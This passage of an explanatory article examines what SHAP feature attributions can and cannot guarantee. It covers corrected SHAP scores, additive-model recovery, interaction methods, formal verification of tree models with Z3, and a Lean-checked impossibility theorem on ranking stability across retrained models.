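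- SHAP has proved its worth in use. Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik made this argument in 2025, citing its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". A good record would still be relevant evidence if someone had checked the explanations against what the models do, but a count of citations does not establish that.

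Another disagreement, over whether the definition of SHAP values has a formal justification, has largely disappeared. *Explainability is Not a Game* said that it lacks one, and a defender could answer that the axioms provide it. By July 2026, Marques-Silva was saying that the theory of Shapley values is correct and that the problem is the value function. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which takes the value function as given.

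### A value function built on guarantees

If the value function causes the problem, one can replace it and keep the Shapley formula. The group's first attempt defined v(S) as the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. For f this gives 1/2 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1, 1/2 with feature 2 and 1 with both. Feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0, which matches their logical relevance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) that their changes to existing SHAP software remove some of the known problems while slowing it down very little.

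The four-feature tree shows why only some of the problems go away. The tree returns only 0 or 1, and its prediction here is 1, so the probability of the same prediction equals the average output. The values are therefore the same as before, including −1/12 for feature 2.

The group's full repair replaces the probability with a test:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

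Létoffé and colleagues call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores. For f they are 1 and 0, and for its twin g they are 0 and 1, so they distinguish two models that have the same ordinary SHAP values. Honours status has a corrected score of 1 in both of the college's models.

In the four-feature tree, a coalition has value 1 if it contains feature 4 and at least one of features 1 and 3. This is the same game as Shapley's glove market, with feature 4 as the owner of the left glove. Feature 4 has a Shapley value of 2/3, features 1 and 3 have 1/6 each, and feature 2 has 0.

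These scores have three properties that the group set as requirements:

- A feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.
- Replacing the model's outputs with other values does not change the scores, provided that outputs different from the prediction remain different from it.
- The scores also work for categories, such as "cat" and "dog", which have no average.

The last two follow directly from the definition, because the test only checks whether an output equals the prediction. The first needs a short argument. If a feature is irrelevant, no abductive explanation includes it. Every sufficient set contains an abductive explanation, so the set would still be sufficient without the feature. The feature therefore never adds anything to a coalition and gets 0. If a feature is relevant, it belongs to some abductive explanation, and it adds 1 when it joins the other members of that set. No feature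 subtracts anything, because fixing more features cannot break a guarantee. The average is therefore above 0, and the cancellation that gives feature 1 of f a SHAP value of 0 cannot occur.

### What the corrected scores lose

The corrected scores always add up to 1 for a non-constant model, so they no longer divide the gap between the prediction and the average. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also do not reflect the size of an effect. If g returned 0.999 instead of 1/2 whenever feature 2 is 0, the scores would still be 0 and 1.

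This problem is worst for models with numerical outputs. Suppose a model prices a house at 1,000 per square metre plus 1 per year of age. Fixing either area or age alone does not guarantee the exact price, but fixing both does, so each feature scores 1/2 even though area matters far more. Ordinary SHAP handles such a linear model well. Allowing the price to vary within a tolerance wide enough to cover the whole effect of age would give area the full score of 1, but the ranking would then depend on the tolerance chosen.

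A guarantee covers every possible input, so even an input that never occurs in practice can make a feature relevant. This strictness may be welcome to someone who has to certify a safety-critical system, but it makes the scores a poor summary of the model's typical behaviour.

### Checking guarantees on a sample

The corrected scores require testing each coalition for sufficiency. This test is fast for a decision tree but infeasible for a large neural network. Létoffé and colleagues know of no fast algorithm for the exact scores. Their tool, nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva describes as still a prototype, therefore estimates the Shapley values from random feature orders and usually tests sufficiency only on a finite sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on the coalition's features has the same prediction as the instance.

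Sampling orders has a known error bound, but the second approximation changes what the scores mean. Suppose the sample for f lacks the input (0,1). Among the three remaining inputs, only (1,1) has feature 2 equal to 1, so feature 2 passes the test by itself, and both features get 1/2. The guarantee that irrelevant features get 0 now holds only for the sample, not for the model.

Using real data as the sample can have the same effect. In the copied-feature example, fixing either feature guarantees the prediction on the inputs that occur, so nuSHAP would give 1/2 to a feature the model does not use. Conditional SHAP has the same drawback.

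### How far nuSHAP and SHAP differ

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' feature rankings on 50 predictions for each of ten tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. nuSHAP used the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. It compares the first feature in each ranking, then the first two, and so on up to five, and each comparison counts half as much as the one before. The table shows the averages when SHAP features are ranked by absolute value.

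| Dataset | Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.50 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.43 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.42 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.19 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.08 |
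| MNIST | neural network | 0.00 |

The table does not support the broad conclusion by Létoffé and colleagues that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. With only five steps, the measure cannot quite reach 1. Its maximum for the four features of iris is 0.94, so an average of 0.84 is close to full agreement. Random rankings would average about 0.41 for four features, about 0.30 for six, as in mux6 and corral, and less for more features. All ten tabular datasets score above the random average for their number of features. However, the agreement is weak on many of them, and for individual predictions it ranged from almost none to complete.

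The result for MNIST may be weak evidence about SHAP. An image has 784 pixels and the corrected scores add up to 1, so the average pixel gets about 0.0013. Létoffé and colleagues set nuSHAP to allow an error of up to 0.0015 in each score. Unless a few pixels hold most of the total, much of the ranking could be noise. The sample averaged only about 2,900 inputs per image, so many sets of pixels could also have passed the sufficiency test by chance.

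The evidence from mux6 and corral is clearer because the samples contained almost all of the 64 possible inputs that six yes/no features allow. The guarantees nuSHAP tested were therefore real, and the overlaps of 0.69 and 0.50 on these datasets reflect a real difference between averages and guarantees.

Marques-Silva reads the low scores as proof that SHAP "produces results of very poor quality", and Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on it. That inference assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is correct. The scores measure how much the two rankings overlap, so they would be just as low if SHAP were right and nuSHAP wrong, or if each tool measured something different and did it well. To decide which ranking is better for a given purpose, researchers would have to test both on a task that neither tool defines, such as finding a shortcut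 planted in the model.

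## The kinds of model for which a guarantee is possible

The impossibility theorem covers rich classes of model, such as neural networks. If someone knows that a model belongs to a narrower class, its SHAP values can support exact conclusions about its behaviour.

### Linear models

For a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the marginal SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ)

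Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the feature's weight. With marginal SHAP, this works even if the features are correlated.

The division is impossible if the feature's value is exactly average, but a second instance with a different value also makes it possible to calculate the weight. Dividing the difference between the two SHAP values by the difference between the two feature values gives the weight without requiring the average.

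A reader who knows the features' averages can calculate all the weights from one explanation, provided none of the instance's features is at its average. The reader can then calculate b from the prediction and so reconstruct the whole model.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). The curves can have any shape, but no feature's effect depends on another feature. The marginal SHAP value of feature j is the height of its curve at the instance, minus the curve's average height:

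φⱼ(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ

SHAP values for many instances trace the curve, shifted up or down by a constant, while a single SHAP value gives only one point on it. The SHAP library can draw this as a dependence plot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The rising, flat and falling functions from the proof of the impossibility theorem all have a SHAP value of 1 at z = 0, but their dependence plots would differ once they included a few more instances near 0.

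In an additive model, the vertical distance between two points on the plot is exactly how much the output changes when the feature changes from one value to the other and everything else stays the same. The guarantee covers only the plotted values, so the curve could take any shape between two plotted incomes.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that marginal SHAP values recover the curves of an additive model however strongly the features depend on each other. Conditional SHAP values do so only if the features are independent. In the copied-feature example, they give feature 2 a value of 1/4 even though the model ignores it.

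They also checked whether the software's estimates are accurate enough for this. They trained an additive model on census data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on its jagged, step-like curve.

### What one interaction does

This link fails when features interact. One example is a model that multiplies two yes/no features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, with all four inputs equally likely. Its average output is 1/4. At (1,1), fixing either feature alone raises the average to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. Each feature adds 1/4 if it is fixed first and 1/2 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 3/8.

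The value of 3/8 consists of 1/4 for the feature's own effect and half of an interaction worth 1/4. Nobody can see this from the number. The additive model

h(x₁, x₂) = 3/4 x₁ + 3/4 x₂ − 1/2

has the same prediction at (1,1), the same average and the same SHAP values. Setting feature 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1 in the product model and by 3/4 in h. Setting both features to 0 still lowers it by only 1 in the product model, but by 3/2 in h.

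A dependence plot does reveal that something is wrong:

| Input | Output of the product model | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

When feature 1 is 1, its SHAP value is either 3/8 or 1/8, depending on feature 2. In an additive model, it would be the same regardless of feature 2. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive, because completeness makes the output a sum of one-feature functions.

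In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use this vertical scatter to bound how far a model f is from an additive one. For each feature, they take the variance of its SHAP value among inputs that share the same value of that feature, and average it over a region of inputs. If the result is at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. In the product model, the scatter around the mean is 1/8 in either direction, so ε is 1/64 and the bound is 4/64, or 1/16. The additive model they construct has exactly this error, so the bound can't be improved in general. The bound weakens as features are added. With 20 features and a typical scatter of 0.01, it allows a typical error of 0.2.

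A partial converse also holds. If f is everywhere within ε of an additive model, the average variance is at most 4ε². Wide scatter therefore proves that the model is not close to additive.

When features are correlated, even a plot with narrow scatter may not show how the output changes when one feature changes. Suppose only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur, and the model is again the product. Feature 1 then has a SHAP value of −1/4 at (0,0) and 1/4 at (1,1). There is no scatter, and an additive model matches f exactly on both inputs. Going by the plot, changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1/2. The output actually falls by 1, because the change leads to (0,1), an input that never occurs and that the bound doesn't cover.

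### Reporting the interactions

One remedy is to score interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1, these are the ordinary SHAP values. With n = 2, the product model gets 1/4 for each feature and 1/4 for the pair, while h gets 3/8 for each feature and 0 for the pair, so the values now distinguish the two models.

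Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than n features, the n-Shapley values recover each component of the model, just as ordinary SHAP values recover the curves of an additive model. The conditions on the value function are the same as before. Two other interaction scores, the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap, equal the n-Shapley values in this case.

Including interaction terms makes the explanation longer and harder to estimate. Ten features have 55 individual and pairwise terms, and 20 features have 1,350 terms if groups of three are included. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern, a pure interaction among k features, using up to a million samples per average. With too few samples, the estimates included effects of single features and small groups that were not in the function. For k = 3, these false effects disappeared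 as the number of samples increased. For k = 7, the interaction was detectable, but estimating it precisely would have required a prohibitive number of samples.

Whether n can be small depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. A random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features at once. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which tended to be less accurate than the additive models. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. So for tables with a modest number of columns, an analyst can often choose a model that SHAP explains exactly and lose little accuracy.

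### Language models with few interactions

Single-word attributions can be badly misleading. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", they give positive credit to "never" and to "fails" separately, although the praise comes from the two together. But a language model's input can have a thousand words, which form 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five, far too many to test one by one for such joint effects.

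Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the search by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. They describe each partly masked text by a list m of ones and zeros, one per word, and write the model's output as

f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(m·k)

where the sum runs over every group k of words and m·k counts the words of the group that are still visible. This is a Fourier transform, and it is exact for any model. There are 2ⁿ weights F(k), and the assumption is that almost all of them are close to zero.

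The method chooses its masks so that the weights fall into 256 buckets, and the results give only each bucket's total. If few weights are large, most buckets that contain a large weight contain only one. Further runs with shifted masks flip the sign of that weight in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. An error-correcting code then identifies the words from the pattern. The program subtracts the weights it has found and tries the remaining buckets again. With the paper's settings, 1,000 words take roughly 38,000 runs of the model.

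The algebra behind the buckets and sign flips is proved, and so is the claim that the method needs little computation when few interactions matter. If many interactions matter, large weights share buckets and the decoding can fail. Kang and colleagues base the assumption that few matter on earlier studies and their own experiments, so it is an observation about the models tested so far.

Kang and colleagues also measured accuracy by comparing the reconstructed function with the real model on 10,000 random masks per text, using film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, the function reproduced the model's outputs up to 20 percent better than single-feature methods. But a random mask hides about half the words, so in a 1,000-word text practically every test hides between 400 and 600 of them. A good score shows that the function predicts the model's response to texts missing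 about half their words, but it is much weaker evidence about the response to deleting one word.

On one of the datasets, the interactions also overlapped with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations are an unstructured set, whereas the method's output describes combinations. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), also assumes that interactions are sparse and aims to need fewer model runs.

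### What a single explanation can rule out

The guarantees for additive models need SHAP values for many instances, but a loan applicant or patient usually gets one explanation. The 2025 work on informativeness, introduced earlier, deals with this case. It asks whether an explanation lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions that remain possible. For n random inputs xᵢ with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, and with g ranging over the functions in the set, the definition is

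complexity = the average, over inputs and labels, of max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. The theorem holds for every tree, every instance x and every sample size n. The proof relies on the fact that the marginal SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share an exact value with x, so a deep tree can put each of them in its own tiny leaf with any output and use its other leaves to produce the required SHAP values. For example, one applicant's explanation does not rule out any combination of outputs for a thousand other randomly drawn applicants.

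The argument works only if the average output is strictly inside the permitted range. If outputs can't exceed 1 and the SHAP values show that the average is exactly 1, the model must return 1 almost everywhere, so the explanation determines nearly all of its outputs.

The same proof works for additive models whose curves are deep trees. This is compatible with the recovery theorem because one instance gives only one point on each curve, and a deep tree can take any value at the other points.

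Some restrictions on the model make SHAP informative again:

- The tree has a known maximum depth K. Such a tree has at most 2^K leaves, and the proof measures complexity on at least that many points.
- The output is constant within each cell of a known grid. If each of d features has k intervals, the theorem holds from n = kᵈ − 1 upwards.

The grid result also requires data throughout the grid. Suppose two features are always equal, so only the diagonal cells contain data, and the average output is known to be 0. The marginal SHAP values then depend on the outputs in the empty cells. Changing those outputs can produce any explanation without affecting the model's predictions on real inputs, so the SHAP values are uninformative.

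Neither restriction helps much with a typical trained model. A sum of 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 300, and 2^300 points is far more than any dataset could contain. With ten features and ten intervals for each, the grid theorem requires at least almost 10 billion points. A neural network doesn't have a known grid.

The two positive proofs also rely only on completeness, which lets the reader calculate the average output by subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction. Any division of the difference between the prediction and the average would therefore be informative, even one that assigned all of it to feature 1. Publishing the average alone would be informative too. Because informativeness is a minimum requirement, SHAP's failure to meet it for deep trees is strong evidence against relying on a single explanation, but its success for shallow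 trees is only weak evidence in its favour.

### Adding a region of stability

A provider can add information to the explanation instead of restricting the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues study explanations that report SHAP values with a region around the instance and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature j. The provider asserts that feature j's SHAP value stays within εⱼ of the reported value everywhere in the region.

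By completeness, outputs within the region can't differ from the prediction by more than the sum of the tolerances. Suppose the prediction is 0.7 and each of ten features has a tolerance of 0.02. Every input in the region has an output between 0.5 and 0.9, so if the cut-off for approval is below 0.5, everyone in the region gets the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is informative if the sum of the tolerances is smaller than either f(x) or 1 − f(x). The theorem covers all trees and all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, including ordinary neural networks that output a probability.

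Here too, the way SHAP divides the credit adds nothing to the proof. The statement "the output stays between 0.5 and 0.9 in this region" would be just as informative by itself. Someone also has to establish the tolerances at every point in the region. The "explanation cards" that the paper proposes for practical use plot the SHAP values of the 50 most similar cases in the data. They don't state tolerances, and a sample of cases can't prove that any tolerance holds throughout the region.

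In a heart disease model made of 100 boosted trees, age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about 0 for a 53-year-old. A doctor might conclude from the dependence plot that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. That could be wrong, because the other SHAP values also change with age, and the plot for age doesn't show them. For one patient, the SHAP values for age rise with age among the 50 most similar patients, yet raising only that patient's age lowers the prediction. Exercise-induced chest pain is a likely cause, since its SHAP value varies between 0.3 and 0.5 among similar patients who have it.

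To catch such cases, the card adds two dotted lines to the plot. For each of the 50 patients, the program varies age alone and records how the model's prediction changes. The lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The plot is a fair guide to the effect of age for these patients if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. The lines are close on one of the published cards, but on another they are too far apart for the plot to be used this way.

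### Running the model instead

The dotted lines, which come from running the model, answer the doctor's question better than the SHAP values do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly as a general approach, once the user has defined the question.

For some models, a finite number of runs can prove how a prediction depends on a feature. The output of a tree ensemble is constant between neighbouring split points, so one run in each interval is enough. A hundred trees of depth 3 have at most 700 splits, so even if all of them used age, 701 runs would establish exactly how one patient's prediction depends on age.

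For a neural network, random tests can support a statistical statement. If 299 random changes all leave the decision the same, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such changes would reverse it. A limit on how steeply the model's output can change also rules out the rare exceptions that random tests could miss. If the output never changes by more than 3 per unit of the feature, testing every 0.01 units determines the output at all points in between to within 0.015. Covering a range of 0.4 this way takes 41 runs of the model for one feature, but about 116 million for five features varied together.

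A loan applicant can't do any of this without access to the model. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that people should get "what-if" access, which would let them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. An applicant who finds a wrong figure in the bank's records could then check whether correcting it reverses the decision. They think EU data protection law may already support such a right, but they acknowledge that access could expose a company's proprietary information.

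Freiesleben and colleagues base their case on theorems about three other explanation methods: LIME, anchors (rules that almost determine the decision for inputs close to the applicant's) and counterfactual explanations, which give a similar input with a different decision. Suppose an applicant rightly believes that a higher income never makes repayment less likely, but LIME gives income a negative weight. If LIME approximates the model closely enough, the model must be wrong about someone with similar features. It may still be right about this applicant, so the conflict alone doesn't justify overturning the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove no such theorem for SHAP, but they argue that a version of Shapley values based on counterfactuals can't reliably show even that the model is wrong about someone similar, because it depends heavily on predictions for inputs far from the applicant's.

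### Proving a rule for every input

Individual runs of a model answer questions about one person, but proving that the model never breaks a rule requires a method that covers all inputs at once. Such a rule can distinguish the twin models f and g, which SHAP fails to do. The rule "raising feature 1 never lowers the output" is true of g, which ignores feature 1, but false of f, whose output falls from 3/2 at (0,1) to 1 at (1,1).

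*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies this idea to earthquake engineering. Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of ground that an earthquake has liquefied. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the ground spread at 42 percent of them. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), the slope of the ground, and the strength of the shaking.

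Kumar wrote down four rules that a sensible model should obey:

- Water table: if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model doesn't predict spreading.
- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- Distance: if the free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model doesn't predict spreading.
- Flat ground: the distance rule holds at least where the slope is under 0.1 percent.

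A tree ensemble compares features with thresholds and adds up constants, so it can be written as a logical formula. Kumar gave this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, to search for an input that breaks the rule. For formulas of this kind, the solver always finishes, and it either returns such an input or proves that none exists.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | none |
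| Boosted trees, with shaking constrained to raise the risk | 69.3% | shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | none |
| Explainable boosting machine, all four features constrained | 67.2% | all except water table |

An explainable boosting machine is a sum of one-feature curves and some pairwise interactions, close to the kind of model that SHAP describes well. It still violated all four rules until it was constrained, so a readable model can behave badly. The constrained version violates the water-table rule only slightly. Of the 33 variants that Kumar compared, none both satisfied every rule and was more than 80 percent accurate. The loss of accuracy is large, given that a model that never predicts spreading would be right for 58 percent of the sites.

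Earlier SHAP results had hinted at the problem. According to Kumar, previous researchers noticed that shaking had negative SHAP values in some regions for boosted trees trained on this dataset, and concluded that stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk. The negative sign alone doesn't establish that, because weaker-than-average shaking would also have a negative value in a correct model. When Kumar computed SHAP values for inputs that break a rule, the feature responsible could rank last of the four, where an engineer who checked only the top-ranked features would miss it.

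The solver's proofs are only as useful as the rules they check. Kumar set the thresholds for Christchurch and says that engineers elsewhere should adjust them. Only four sites in the training data meet the conditions of the distance rule, and only one meets those of the flat-ground rule. A violation of either rule may therefore affect few real sites, and it shows what the model would do where it had almost no data to learn from.

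## Machine-checked limits on rankings across retrained models

The guarantees so far apply to a single trained model. But companies retrain their models, and retraining can change how the features rank even if the new version is just as accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads (May 2026), proves that no single ranking can meet three requirements across such models. A computer checked the proof, making it the most literal example of a formal proof about feature attributions.

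### What a proof checker guarantees

The three researchers used Lean, a language for writing definitions, axioms and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. People still have to read the definitions to understand what the theorem's statement means, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. They also have to judge any axioms the author has added. Lean's *Axioms* chapter shows that if someone adds a false statement as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 2 = 5. Lean can list the axioms behind each theorem, so readers know which ones to examine.

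Reading the theorem statements is especially important here because AI agents wrote most of the code. The project grew from 49 theorems to 305 in a single session. The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it, but it doesn't check whether a theorem's name accurately describes what the theorem states.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns scores for whole models, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value. It assumes that two models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. The copied-feature example, in which x₁ always equals x₂, satisfies this assumption. A model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ are equally accurate, but in each model, the returned feature has an average absolute marginal SHAP value of 1/2 and the other feature has a value of 0.

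The three requirements for a ranking are:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Decisive: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. The paper's word is "complete", but this has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the right total.

Suppose a ranking meets all three. Because it is decisive, it puts one of the two features first, say x₁. Because it is stable, it does so for both models. But the second model gives x₂ the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put x₂ first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts x₂ first instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model, which gives x₁ the higher score.

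This core theorem assumes only that the two models disagree and uses none of the project's axioms about how models behave. An appendix describes the idea as simple: "a constant ranking cannot agree with conflicting instances".

Under these definitions, the contradiction doesn't depend on the third requirement. A ranking faithful to the first model must put x₁ above x₂, and one faithful to the second must put x₂ above x₁, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. A tie is not faithful to either model, because a faithful ranking must order two features whenever their scores differ. The paper's slogan, "pick two", is accurate only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may leave features tied but may not reverse a model's order. The contradiction then depends on all three requirements, so any two can be met together.

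### What "faithful" means here

In the theorem, a ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's attribution scores. The theorem doesn't test whether those scores reflect what the model does, and it would hold even if they came from a random number generator, as long as two models got opposite orders. It therefore doesn't address whether a reader can infer a model's behaviour from its attributions, which is the question Bilodeau and colleagues studied.

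SHAP rankings can differ between retrained models even when SHAP is right about each one. In the copied-feature example, one model uses x₁ and the other uses x₂, and the marginal SHAP values are correct for both.

The paper doesn't account for this when it discusses audits. It describes two auditors who train the same kind of model on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. They reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race, and the paper calls the result a coin flip. But the auditors examined different models, so both could be right. An audit of the model a bank uses doesn't have this source of randomness.

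The theorem is also about rankings for whole models, while a rejected applicant gets an explanation of one prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that if the overall ranking is unstable, individual explanations are at least as unstable on average, but this isn't true in general. Suppose two people have the following absolute SHAP values.

| | Person 1: features 1 and 2 | Person 2: features 1 and 2 | Average: features 1 and 2 |
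|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4, 1 | 1, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Retrained model | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 1.5, 2.5 |

The overall order reverses, but the order for each person stays the same.

Individual explanations can still be very unstable. One of the paper's simulations used 25 models trained on 10,000 artificial loan applications with five correlated income features. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent got a different main reason depending on which model produced the explanation.

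### When correlated features change places

According to the paper, the premise always holds for standard training methods when features are correlated. The argument is that if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. A training method that favours neither feature is equally likely to produce a model that ranks either one higher.

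This argument applies only if the features are interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make them so. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size have a correlation of 0.98 and are about equally important. Their order varied across 50 retrained models, with the less common order appearing in 48 percent of them. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order was stable.

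A simple formula describes the cases in between. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, the share of models with the less common order is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The flip rate is 50 percent when Δ is 0, 16 percent when Δ equals σ, and about 2 percent when Δ is twice σ. The researchers compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when Δ/σ was above 0.5, but below that it predicted an average of 40 percent, while the observed average was 18 percent.

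Boosted trees are especially prone to these reversals because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that whichever correlated feature the first tree uses gains a small advantage, which later trees add to. They tested this on simulated data with five equally important features. In a single model, importance became more concentrated in one feature as the number of trees grew. Dividing the same number of trees among independent models and averaging the results prevented this.

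The ranking can change only if something varies between training runs. When the researchers turned off random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. Training on different subsets of the data made the rankings differ again.

Conditional SHAP values avoid this problem in the copied-feature example, because they give the two features equal scores in both models. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a theorem that conditional values don't help when two features have equal effects and matching causal roles. But the theorem's proof starts from a model in which the features' conditional scores differ, and no such model exists if the features are exact copies. The paper's experiment doesn't show how often the problem remains for imperfect copies, because it used the SHAP library's "interventional" mode, which computes marginal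 rather than conditional values.

### What the axioms add

The paper also makes numerical claims about boosted trees, and these do depend on axioms. For a model with T trees and two features with correlation ρ, it assumes as axioms that the feature used at the first split accounts for T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other for (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). It also assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. Dividing the first count by the second gives the theorem that the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

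Lean confirms that this ratio follows from the axioms. The researchers measured the ratio of split counts in real XGBoost models, and it was often very different from the derived ratio.

| Correlation | Ratio in the theorem | Trees of depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

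The proof is correct, but at high correlations the axioms describe idealized boosting that XGBoost doesn't perform. The researchers recommend treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and they fit a corrected version that works better for trees of depth 1. The code page of *The Attribution Impossibility* lists 6 axioms instead of the paper's 16 because it turns several of them, including the split counts, into definitions, which can't be false but can still fail to describe XGBoost.

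The first version of the axioms contained two contradictions. One axiom was that in any collection of models, each correlated feature gets the first split equally often. A collection that contains the same model several times violates this. Another was that correlated features have equal total importance over any collection, which conflicts with the split counts for the same reason. With either contradiction, Lean would have accepted a proof of any statement, including the negation of each theorem.

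The researchers noticed both problems while translating their argument into Lean, after ordinary review had missed them. Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent, as its documentation warns, but the researchers found the problems because they had to write out every assumption exactly. The corrected theorems apply only to balanced collections, in which each correlated feature gets the first split equally often. To show that no contradictions remain among the 14 axioms about models, the researchers also constructed an example with four features and four models that satisfies all of them.

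### How common the problem is

To find out how often rankings change in practice, the researchers surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. They then checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10 percent).

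By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. Any correlated pair counted, including two features near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature".

The paper gives the survey's statistical power as 32 percent in some places and about 60 percent in others. Both figures are in an appendix. The survey detects a pair 32 percent of the time if the pair's less common order has a true probability of 10 percent, and about 60 percent of the time if that probability is 15 percent.

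The researchers conclude that 68 percent is a conservative lower bound, but the survey can also overcount. A pair whose true rate is only 5 percent still has a 7.5 percent chance of reaching 3 in 20. If a dataset had 30 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of at least one reaching 3 in 20 would be about 90 percent. This may partly explain why nearly all datasets with many features counted as unstable. The survey is good evidence that some reordering is common in benchmark data, but not that the true figure is above 68 percent.

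### Averaging over many models

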